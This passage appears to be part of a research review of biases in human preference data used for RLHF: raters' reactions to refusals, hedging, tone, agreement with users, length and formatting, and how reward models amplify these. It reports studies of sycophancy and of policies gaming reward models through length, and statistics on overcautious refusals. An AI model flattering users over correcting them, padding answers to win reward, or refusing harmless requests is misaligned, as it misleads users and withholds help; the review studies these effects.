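Some of these votes may still reflect impatience with overcautious models. In one pair, the user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it and the other declined because the story implied harmful acts. A voter who wanted a dark comic story would have had good reason to prefer the first. The description "refuses the request" is also imprecise. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature must also detect evasions and half-answers.

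People mark down refusals of harmless requests too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error and another rate their overall quality. The requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and explanations of how to do things, so there was rarely a good reason to refuse. Refusing lowered the overall rating more than any other error, and much more than getting a fact wrong.

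A second audit of Chatbot Arena gives almost the same figure for refusals. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a toolkit in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks which response in a pair shows more of each of 40 traits. They summarise each trait with a measure called strength, which is the agreement between the trait and the human choice beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. Because they set chance agreement at one half, this works out as

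strength = (pairs where the chosen response has more of the trait − pairs where it has less) / all pairs

Refusing has a strength of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying Movva and colleagues' win-rate change by the share of pairs puts their result on roughly the same scale, and −31 points × 16% is about −5 points, or −0.05. The match is reassuring because the two audits measure refusals in quite different ways, although they draw on some of the same votes.

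Strength is low for rare traits, even when they strongly predict the choice. One response was more offensive than the other in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs that Findeis and colleagues examined, so the strength of that trait is 0.005. But the more offensive response won about 87% of those 70 pairs.

HH-RLHF appears to show the opposite preference, since engaging with violent or illegal requests has a win-rate change of −14 there. But in the harmless part, the crowdworkers' task was to identify the more harmful response, so the result partly reflects their ability to recognise harm. It doesn't show that they would have voted for a refusal if they had wanted the content themselves. The same caution applies to PKU-SafeRLHF, where fulfilling a harmful request has a win-rate change of −34, because its annotators were also told to judge harmlessness.

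Not every dataset made for training penalises compliance. In the Tulu 3 mixture, the preference data used to train the Tulu 3 models, responses that fulfil requests that violate content guidelines have a win-rate change of +10.

### Confidence and hedging

Raters' dislike of hedging is more consistent across datasets. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points in HH-RLHF, those that express uncertainty instead of answering lose 10 in PRISM, and those with cautious framing lose 21 on Chatbot Arena. Definitive answers gain 8 points on Reddit, and 9 points over hedging or refusing in PKU-SafeRLHF.

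However, most of these features combine expressing uncertainty with not answering. Someone who rejects "it depends, you should ask a professional" may want an answer rather than false confidence. Movva and colleagues raise this concern about HH-RLHF, where a reward model could learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty when it should only learn to help where it can.

The deflection result for HH-RLHF is also an average over its two parts. The feature for complying or engaging with the topic instead of deflecting has a change of −4, so both deflecting and engaging seem to count against a response. This makes sense if the helpful part favours answering and the harmless part favours declining.

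Among HH-RLHF raters, direct advice beat clarifying questions by 7 points, but asking the user "why" gained 4 points and closing with a question like "Anything else?" gained 8. Unlike a closing question, a clarifying question delays the answer.

PRISM comes closer to separating uncertainty from evasion. Its participants disfavoured definitive opinions, but less than they disfavoured responses that wouldn't give an opinion. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with the topic and stay balanced. That is plausible, but two other PRISM features complicate that reading. A feature described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions has a change of +5, while one described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone has a change of −8. The descriptions are almost the same but the signs are opposite, so at least one description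 must fail to capture what its feature responds to.

On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues report a strength of 0.10 for confident statements, −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, and −0.07 for an avoidant tone. They don't control for length, and verbosity has a strength of 0.16. If Gemini tends to rate longer responses as more confident, some of the 0.10 is due to length.

Confidence is also hard for a model to label. Findeis and colleagues compared newer chatbots with GPT-4o, using both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as labellers. For GPT-5.1 Chat, the strength for confident statements was −0.12 with Gemini's labels and +0.44 with Claude's, so even which chatbot came out as more confident depended on the labeller. For refusals, the two labellers' results differed by no more than 0.01 on any chatbot. The estimate for refusals on Chatbot Arena is therefore much more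 trustworthy than the one for confidence.

Hosking and colleagues avoided part of this problem by varying the tone themselves. They gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the responses for assertiveness, quality and errors. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers note that this could mean people like assertive responses or that good responses sound more assertive.

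The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers left refusals out of this comparison because the instruction to be cautious had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

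Raters may therefore prefer a confident answer because they like its tone or because the tone keeps them from noticing that the answer is wrong. An audit that controls for accuracy using raters' own judgments of accuracy would miss the second effect, because those judgments already depend on tone.

### Formality, jokes and enthusiasm

In Movva and colleagues' cross-dataset test, several features were preferred in some datasets and disfavored in others. They had GPT-5 mini label the same features in 10,000 pairs per dataset and, for each feature, left out datasets where it occurred in fewer than 5% of pairs.

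| Feature | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses negative consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. In general, preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena were the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers used a single judge, so the reversals are unlikely to come from different interpretations of "informal". But they picked features that looked interesting, so the test doesn't show how common reversals are.

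Findeis and colleagues also find that PRISM's participants preferred less casual and more polite language. Two audits with different judges now support the result for casual language. The politeness result is less certain because labels from Gemini and Claude can give opposite results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more polite than GPT-4o according to Gemini's labels (0.47) but less polite according to Claude's (−0.22).

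For HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra report that sentiment and politeness have almost no correlation with being chosen (0.017 and −0.007). Movva and colleagues report a change of +14 points for a neutral, non-profane tone in the same dataset. These results are compatible because the responses differ on this tone feature in only 11% of pairs, so its effect averages about 1.5 points over the whole dataset and would barely show up in a correlation across all responses. Oprea and Bâra also find that extreme toxicity scores are more common among rejected responses, which fits a dislike of profanity that matters in a minority of pairs.

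Enthusiastic replies seem to do better on Chatbot Arena. In April 2025, Arena, the organisation behind the site, extended its style control to emoji and emotional tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's replies in a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and the ranking regression adjusted for tone along with length and formatting. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose.

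Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative responses beat them, 54% to 46%. Arena suggests this may be because some users ask a model to "roast" them and reward the one that does.

These win rates are raw, and Arena warns that positivity may be correlated with better answers. Movva and colleagues also find less evidence that voters prefer cheerfulness, since responses on Chatbot Arena that omit pleasantries and get to the point have a change of +5. Voters may like warmth in the answer but not in a preamble.

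The experimental Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena had a very different tone from the version Meta released publicly at about the same time. Findeis and colleagues had the public version answer the same prompts and compared the responses. The Arena version was more enthusiastic in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.95), more verbose (0.97) and less formal (−0.37). The site's voters tend to reward all three differences. The comparison can't show why the two versions differed.

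### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues argued in 2023 that human feedback is partly responsible for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Their evidence included the HH-RLHF regression, in which agreeing with the user was among the strongest predictors of the rater's choice. Raters also favored truthful responses, but with truthfulness and the other features held equal, they were more likely to choose a response that agreed with the user.

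Agreeing with a user is often right, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. The regression had a feature for whether a response matched the user's views but none for whether those views were correct, so it couldn't separate warranted agreement from flattery.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then classified each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or impossible to verify, and scored how far each response agreed, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

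The first measure counted all agreement, warranted or not. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column excludes ties.

| Dataset | Chosen agrees more | Equal | Chosen agrees less | Gap | More agreeable response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | **+10.6** | 59% |
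| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | **+8.6** | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | **+1.5** | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because its paired responses differ in agreement more often. When they differ, the more agreeable response wins equally often in both datasets. Ties alone can't explain Community Alignment's small gap, since the more agreeable response wins barely more than half of the comparisons that aren't tied.

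Splitting the comparisons by the kind of claim shows where agreement pays:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | **+23.4** | **−2.3** |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
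| Unsupported, about the user's own character | – | – | −7.7 |

Much of the preference is for agreement with valid claims, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favor of agreement shrinks from 14.5 points for valid factual claims to 3.4 for invalid moral ones. On Chatbot Arena, however, the gap for invalid moral claims is the largest in the table, so users who make such claims tend to vote for the model that agrees with them.

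Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement directly, as a yes-or-no label on each response. Chosen responses were only 2.3 points more likely to show it in HH-RLHF, 2.0 on Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also penalised the opposite error, challenging a user who is right. On Chatbot Arena, chosen responses were 4.1 points less likely to do that. A model trained on these votes could therefore learn, reasonably, to avoid needless pushback, and then agree in cases where it shouldn't.

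Preferences also varied with users' openness to correction. Chatbot Arena users who made invalid claims but signalled that they welcomed disagreement slightly preferred the response that agreed less (a gap of −3.5).

These gaps don't control for length or for which model wrote the response. The researchers show only groups with more than 100 comparisons, but the gap in a group just above that limit could easily be off by more than 10 points, and they give no margins of error for the +23.4 or the −2.3. The labels are also uncertain. Two other models repeated the grading and agreed only moderately with the first about which responses were inappropriate (kappas of 0.39 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All three models did find a positive overall gap in each of the three datasets, and the gap was smallest in Community Alignment.

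Sharma and colleagues' finding that people prefer responses that agree with the user holds up in HH-RLHF and extends to Chatbot Arena, but most of this preference doesn't count as sycophancy once the user's claim is taken into account. The sycophantic part is small on average but may be large for particular kinds of claims.

### Why the datasets differ

Sampling explains part of the difference. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, but some of PRISM's 21 models declined to discuss topics such as abortion, while Community Alignment's responses rarely differed in whether they refused. In PRISM, an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment has a change of +44, and a lack of substance about Israel and Palestine has a change of −18. Community Alignment mostly can't measure preferences about refusing, and none of the 31 features that Movva and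 colleagues describe in it is about refusing. Its raters may still dislike refusals as much as Chatbot Arena's voters do.

The two datasets also have different participants and models, and PRISM has a 50-word limit, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. A better test would show the same people both sets of responses to the same prompts.

Sampling can also change the sign of an effect by changing which other traits a feature is correlated with. Suppose that the most casual models in PRISM were weak, while some of the strongest models on Chatbot Arena were casual. Casual responses would then tend to lose in PRISM and win on Chatbot Arena, even if raters were indifferent to informality. Movva and colleagues' regressions don't control for the model, so they can't rule this out.

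The prompts and the rater's role are probably just as important. The same person could easily show different preferences in different datasets. A Chatbot Arena voter wrote the request and wants it fulfilled, so they see a refusal as a failure. A crowdworker in the harmless part of HH-RLHF was trying to provoke the model and had no use for the answer. Reddit readers vote on answers to other people's questions and may upvote a joke because it entertained them. PRISM's participants discussed subjects such as religion and abortion, where a joke is more likely to offend.

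Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for agreement. They suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may think of themselves as judging values. Restricting Community Alignment to English left the gap near zero, at +0.7, so language doesn't explain the contrast with the two English datasets. Among its US raters, however, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, so the overall figure overstates how consistently the dataset's raters resist flattery.

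The effect of the raters themselves is easiest to see in MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same 10,000 pairs. Findeis and colleagues find that the preference for formal language has a strength of 0.10 and 0.11 in two sets of expert labels, 0.12 and 0.13 in two sets of non-expert labels, and 0.17 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Even for the five traits on which these groups differed most, the preferences varied only in strength, not direction. This makes it less likely that the raters alone explain the reversals between datasets, although experts and non-experts doing the same paid task may be more alike than a crowdworker and an anonymous visitor to Chatbot Arena.

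### What mixing the datasets does

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to all the labels and does not account for disagreement between groups of raters, so Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the change of −34 for fulfilling a harmful request means that the refusal wins about 67% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a refusal wins about 35% of the time. In a mixture with equal numbers of these pairs from each dataset, refusals would win about 51% of the time. A reward model with a single weight for refusing would then be almost indifferent to refusals, although neither group of raters was. With three times as many pairs from Chatbot Arena, refusals would win about 43% of the time, and the model would learn to avoid them. The relative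 sizes of the datasets would therefore determine how the model treats refusals, probably without anyone intending it.

Real reward models take both the prompt and the response as input, so they don't have to average in this way. One could learn that refusing is good when a request resembles those in PKU-SafeRLHF and bad when it resembles those on Chatbot Arena. That is useful if the resemblance reflects how harmful the request is. But the datasets also differ in wording, topic and format, and a reward model could rely on those differences instead. It might then favour refusal when a dangerous request is phrased like a safety test and compliance when the same request is written as fiction.

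Mixing datasets does less harm where their preferences agree. Most of them favour direct, relevant answers, and pooling the labels gives the reward model more evidence for that preference. Before combining datasets, developers could use a single judge to check each one for the same features, as in the cross-dataset test, and look for features that are preferred in one dataset but not in another. For each of these, they would have to decide which raters to follow, or whether the preference should depend on the prompt.

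## Whether raters know and share these preferences

An audit can show that raters favour longer answers without showing whether they realise it or how many of them share the preference. PRISM helps show whether raters know their preferences, because its participants described what they wanted before they rated anything. Some raters in Community Alignment labelled hundreds of comparisons each, which is enough to estimate individual tastes and helps show how widely a preference is shared.

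### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Before their first conversation, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities of a language model were to them, from 0 to 100. After each conversation, they were asked again about seven of these qualities: being factual and informative, being helpful, being well written, being safe, being creative, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's values. Participants initially rated nearly all seven as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, and only reflecting the participant's values averaged much lower, at 54. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which compare each of a person's ratings with that person's own average.

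They then tested whether people who gave a quality a higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. In the regression on PRISM, they let the weight on each quality vary with the priority:

weight on a quality = average weight + γ × stated priority

If γ is zero, people's stated priorities say nothing about what they reward. The result depended on how the researchers measured the quality, which they did in three ways:

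- A *text proxy* is one feature computed from the response. For safety, it is the number of phrases urging caution.
- A *lens composite* is a weighted sum of all twelve text features. The weights reflect how well each feature predicts participants' own impressions of the quality.
- An *aggregate profile* ignores the text of the response and uses the model's reputation. It is the average score that other participants gave the model on that quality, so all of GPT-4's responses get the same score for safety.

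The researchers built the composites and profiles from half the participants and applied them to the other half, so nobody's own impressions entered the test.

| Measure of the quality | Average γ, each measure alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Aggregate profile | **0.93** | **0.85** |

In the main planned test, which used only the text proxies, the average γ was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), so it could easily be zero. With the profiles, the average was clearly positive. For example, people who prioritized safety tended to rate models higher if other people found those models safe.

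The text proxies probably failed because most of them don't measure what people perceive. Responses with more cautionary phrases did not seem safer to participants, so someone who wanted safe answers had no reason to reward those phrases. Responses more similar to the prompt barely seemed more helpful. The result of 0.09 is therefore poor evidence that people lack insight into their own preferences.

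The profile result has a different weakness. Models that participants found factual also tended to seem helpful and well written (the seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92), so people with strong priorities might simply have liked good models more. To check this, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different quality. The average γ dropped to −0.06, so the match between priority and quality matters. But a profile averages many people's impressions, which makes it less noisy than a feature of a single response, and this may explain some of its advantage.

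Length can influence these ratings even if people reward exactly the qualities they name. Participants found longer responses more factual and responses with lists more helpful. The association between length and perceived factuality was 0.09 standard deviations when the researchers compared the chosen response's length with that of the alternatives, and 0.16 when they used its own length. Participants rated responses with refusal phrases as less helpful (−0.12) and less creative (−0.11). For five of the seven qualities, the text feature most closely related to participants' impressions was one the survey had not covered.

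A participant who says she wants factual answers and then picks the longest one may therefore be sincere and consistent, but unaware of how much its length made it seem factual.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

PRISM's survey had no question about length, but participants could mention it in written comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find explicit requests, such as complaints that an answer was too long. Using these rules, they found at least one request for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants, and at least one for shorter answers from 7%.

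People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. For each conversation, the researchers took the share of the participant's other conversations with requests for shorter answers and subtracted the share with requests for longer ones. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a drop of 0.78 rating points in the weight on length, which averaged 5.56. For someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimate implies a weight of about zero. When the score used only earlier conversations, the drop was 0.68 points, so people's requests also predicted their later ratings.

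Participants' comments on a conversation had no detectable relation to how heavily length weighed in their ratings there. This is surprising, but a participant may give the longest answer the top rating and still wish it were shorter.

The rules also missed about four fifths of real requests, according to an independent coder who read 222 comments. The coder judged that about three quarters of the requests the rules did flag were real. Requests for shorter answers were especially rare, with only 22 comments flagged outside the samples that the researchers used to write the rules.

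Still, these comments contained information that the survey answers lacked. Once the regression included the comments, participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities added no detectable information about how they weighted length. At least some people know what length they prefer and will mention it unprompted.

### Explanations of individual choices

Many of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their autoencoder had found. GPT-5 checked whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features active in the pair of responses being compared. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked four random inactive features instead.

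The autoencoder was not given the raters' explanations, so the match is good evidence that its features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about why people chose as they did, because the features describe how two responses differ whether or not the difference affected the choice. The matching rules also ignored direction, so a rater's praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

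People can also give convincing explanations for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People failed to report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

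One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Other justifications were vague, and some still described the response the person first chose.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the writer remembers the choice, let alone knows what caused it. This doesn't mean the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page displayed only one response, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred.

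PRISM's participants also rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These ratings were associated with how strongly they thought the response had that quality (0.55 standard deviations), but barely with the response's relative length (0.045). Participants answered the two similarly worded sets of questions together, which probably strengthened the first association. An auditor who relied on participants' stated reasons would still have missed the importance of length.

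### When raters disagree

Most public datasets have one label per pair, which makes it impossible to tell a minority preference from a careless mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref (four annotators) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a slight difference or none.

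The researchers read samples of these disagreements and classified their likely causes, often finding more than one per pair. They identified length or level of detail as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. In one pair that differed in length, the answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and agreed with each other only moderately.

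Some disagreement between raters may have nothing to do with taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot. Raters may also want the same thing but interpret the task differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

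Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators are consistent, for instance by showing them the same item twice. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Some of that change could come from losing real minority views, since an inconsistent annotator may still have opinions.

### Lists and paragraphs in Community Alignment

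With enough labels from each person, an audit can separate lasting differences in taste from random clicks. Movva and colleagues did this with a random-slopes model, which gives each rater their own weight for a feature. They assumed that these weights form a bell curve around the average. The width of the curve, its standard deviation, measures how much raters differ.

The researchers ran a separate regression for each rater, then combined the results. Individual estimates would differ somewhat by chance even if everyone had the same taste, so in the second step they estimated how much variation remained after accounting for chance.

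In the table, a negative average means that raters tend to dislike the feature. The last column shows the share of raters whose preference runs opposite to the average. Movva and colleagues estimated the 18% figure, and the other shares are calculated from the average and spread, assuming the weights form a bell curve.

| Feature of the response | Average weight | Spread between raters | Raters with the opposite taste |
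|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | **0.42** | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Doesn't discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Raters disagree by far the most about whether responses should use prose or lists. For the average rater, one standard deviation more prose lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 41%. The chance rises slightly to 51% for raters whose preference for prose is one standard deviation above average, and falls to 31% for those one standard deviation below. Many raters have the opposite preference about food, but this hardly affects their choices because nearly all the weights are close to zero.

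Careless raters could account for part of these spreads. Someone who clicks at random has a weight near zero on every feature, which widens the spread for any feature that others care about. But random clicking would widen the spreads for practical suggestions and prose about equally, since the two features have average weights of similar size, and the spread for practical suggestions is only half as large as the spread for prose. Much of the disagreement about lists therefore seems to be real. The estimates were also similar when the researchers split the raters in half.

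The preference for prose or lists varies with age, education and gender. Preferences about outlines and templates vary by country, and reactions to sustainability vary by country and political views. Movva and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, so a difference between education groups could partly reflect age. In a dataset this large, a statistically significant difference between groups can also be small.

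### Individual differences in PRISM and Chatbot Arena

The minorities are similar in PRISM, where Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that about a tenth of participants prefer shorter answers and about a sixth prefer fewer lists and headings, again assuming a bell curve. Identifying these people is much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when each person's conversations were split in half, the two estimates of their weight on length were almost uncorrelated (0.02). In the researchers' simulations, correlations were nearly as low even when people really did differ.

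For Chatbot Arena, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter responses, close to the figure for PRISM. Users are split much more evenly on other features. A response with a table wins 54% of the time with a user of average tastes, but 42% of users would prefer the one without it. Emoji have a small positive effect on average, although 46% of users dislike them, and users are even more divided on links.

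Fradkin and colleagues inferred the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of choices, without following individual users from vote to vote, so some of that spread may come from the same person wanting different things at different times. In PRISM, the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, which suggests that this matters.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, and compared these rankings with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the average correlation was 0.04, which would mean that the overall ranking is almost no help in predicting a typical user's ranking. With Elo, a rating system from chess that updates the scores after every vote, the average correlation was 0.43.

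The two methods were applied to the same votes, so such a large gap between their results suggests that the personal rankings are unreliable. The average user cast about 59 votes on 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of them. With so few votes, even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. Simulating users who all share the overall ranking would show how much of the divergence is due to chance.

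### What "hidden" can mean

Raters' preferences for length and formatting in PRISM are hidden mainly in the sense that the survey didn't ask about them. Five text features that the survey left out, including length, lists and refusal phrases, explained an additional 3.6% of the variation in ratings within conversations, compared with 3.1% for the seven text proxies. Developers could uncover some of these preferences by asking raters how long they like answers to be.

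Averages hide other preferences, such as when some raters strongly like emoji and others strongly dislike them. Finding these preferences requires several labels per pair or many labels per rater, and developers often don't publish that data. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels, and HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs that raters disagreed on most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to get the individual labels released for their study.

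There is much less evidence that raters are unaware of their own preferences. Wu's participants were often wrong about which response they had chosen, but people can forget a particular choice and still know that they like short answers. None of these studies asked people whether they prefer longer answers and then checked the reply against their choices. Such a study would need far more than six conversations per person.

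## What reward models learn from these regularities

When a rater chooses the longer answer, the preference label doesn't record why, so a reward model may learn to reward length as well as content. Training a policy against that model can then turn a slight bias in the labels into a large change in how a chatbot writes.

### How a small lean becomes a large shift

Suppose that one type of response wins 55.7% of its comparisons with the other type. This is the rate at which the longer response wins in WebGPT. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the difference in score that fits this rate:

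ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

The policy then maximises its score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. In the best possible policy, the probability of each response is proportional to

probability under the starting model × e^(score / λ)

An advantage of 0.23 points therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured type by e^(0.23 / λ).

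| λ | Odds multiplied by | Share if it starts at 50% | Share if it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 55.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | **91%** | 34% |
| 0.04 | 306 | 99.7% | 94% |

With λ at 1, a policy that starts at 50% ends up matching the raters' win rate. With λ at 0.1, it reaches 91%, because the penalty for moving that far is small. The move raises the average score by 0.09 points and adds a penalty of 0.04. Going to 100% would raise the score by only another 0.02 points and the penalty by another 0.03.

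This illustrative calculation assumes that the reward model fits the win rate exactly and gives every response of the favoured type the same bonus. Apart from that bonus, scores are assumed to have the same spread in both types. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, although real training usually stops earlier. It divides responses into two types, although length varies by degree. How strongly a given λ restrains the policy depends on the scale of the scores.

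The assumption about spread matters most, because without it even the direction of the shift can't be inferred from an average win rate. Suppose responses with lists beat nine tenths of the plain ones 60% of the time, but beat the remaining tenth, which are excellent, only 1% of the time. Lists then win 54% of the comparisons, and an audit would report a lean towards lists. But a reward model that fits every comparison scores the plain responses 0.09 points higher on average. With λ at 0.1, training would move the policy almost entirely to the excellent plain responses.

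Shapira and colleagues tested a simpler prediction, that the type of response with the higher average score becomes more common. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As the number of responses grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

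This supports the claim that reward models' scores affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that human labels produced those scores. The reward models also favoured the correction on most of the questions.

### The early evidence on length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues traced the role of length from labels to reward model to policy. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three of the datasets in the earlier table of length heuristics.

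In sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between a response's length and its reward model score was between 0.55 and 0.72. The labels favored longer responses much less strongly, especially in WebGPT, where the correlation was strongest.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked the difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the model usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not the rater had chosen it. In the great majority of the model's confident mistakes, the rater had preferred the shorter response. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the rater's choice, has an outsized influence on what the model learns.

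They then trained policies against these reward models and separated two sources of improvement. A policy can write better responses of the same length, or it can write longer ones. They measured the first by comparing scores before and after training within narrow length groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
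| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | **2%** | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise because responses became so much longer after training that few length groups contained responses from both before and after. With λ three times as high, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

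The last row comes from policies that never used a learned reward model. Their reward depended only on how close a response came to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The policies trained on length beat the starting model about as often as the ones trained on preferences did. The judges were OpenAI models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may be biased towards longer responses, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length had evidently changed other features of the responses too. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the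 target length.

The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the learned reward model than against the judges. On WebGPT, the learned reward led to responses almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, but the results differed by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The formula for the best possible policy also fits Singhal and colleagues' training runs only loosely. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average response on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, as expected from a stronger penalty, but it made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

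### Reward models and edited formatting

A correlation between length and score leaves some doubt about what the model rewards. For formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed much of that doubt by using their edited pairs, which differ in only one pattern. The table shows how often each model scored the version with the pattern higher, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links |
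|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% |

FsfairX was trained on the collection of 700,000 pairs in which only about 2% of responses contain bold text, yet it scores bold text higher in nearly every pair. So a pattern can be too rare to matter much in an audit of the labels and still consistently affect the reward model.

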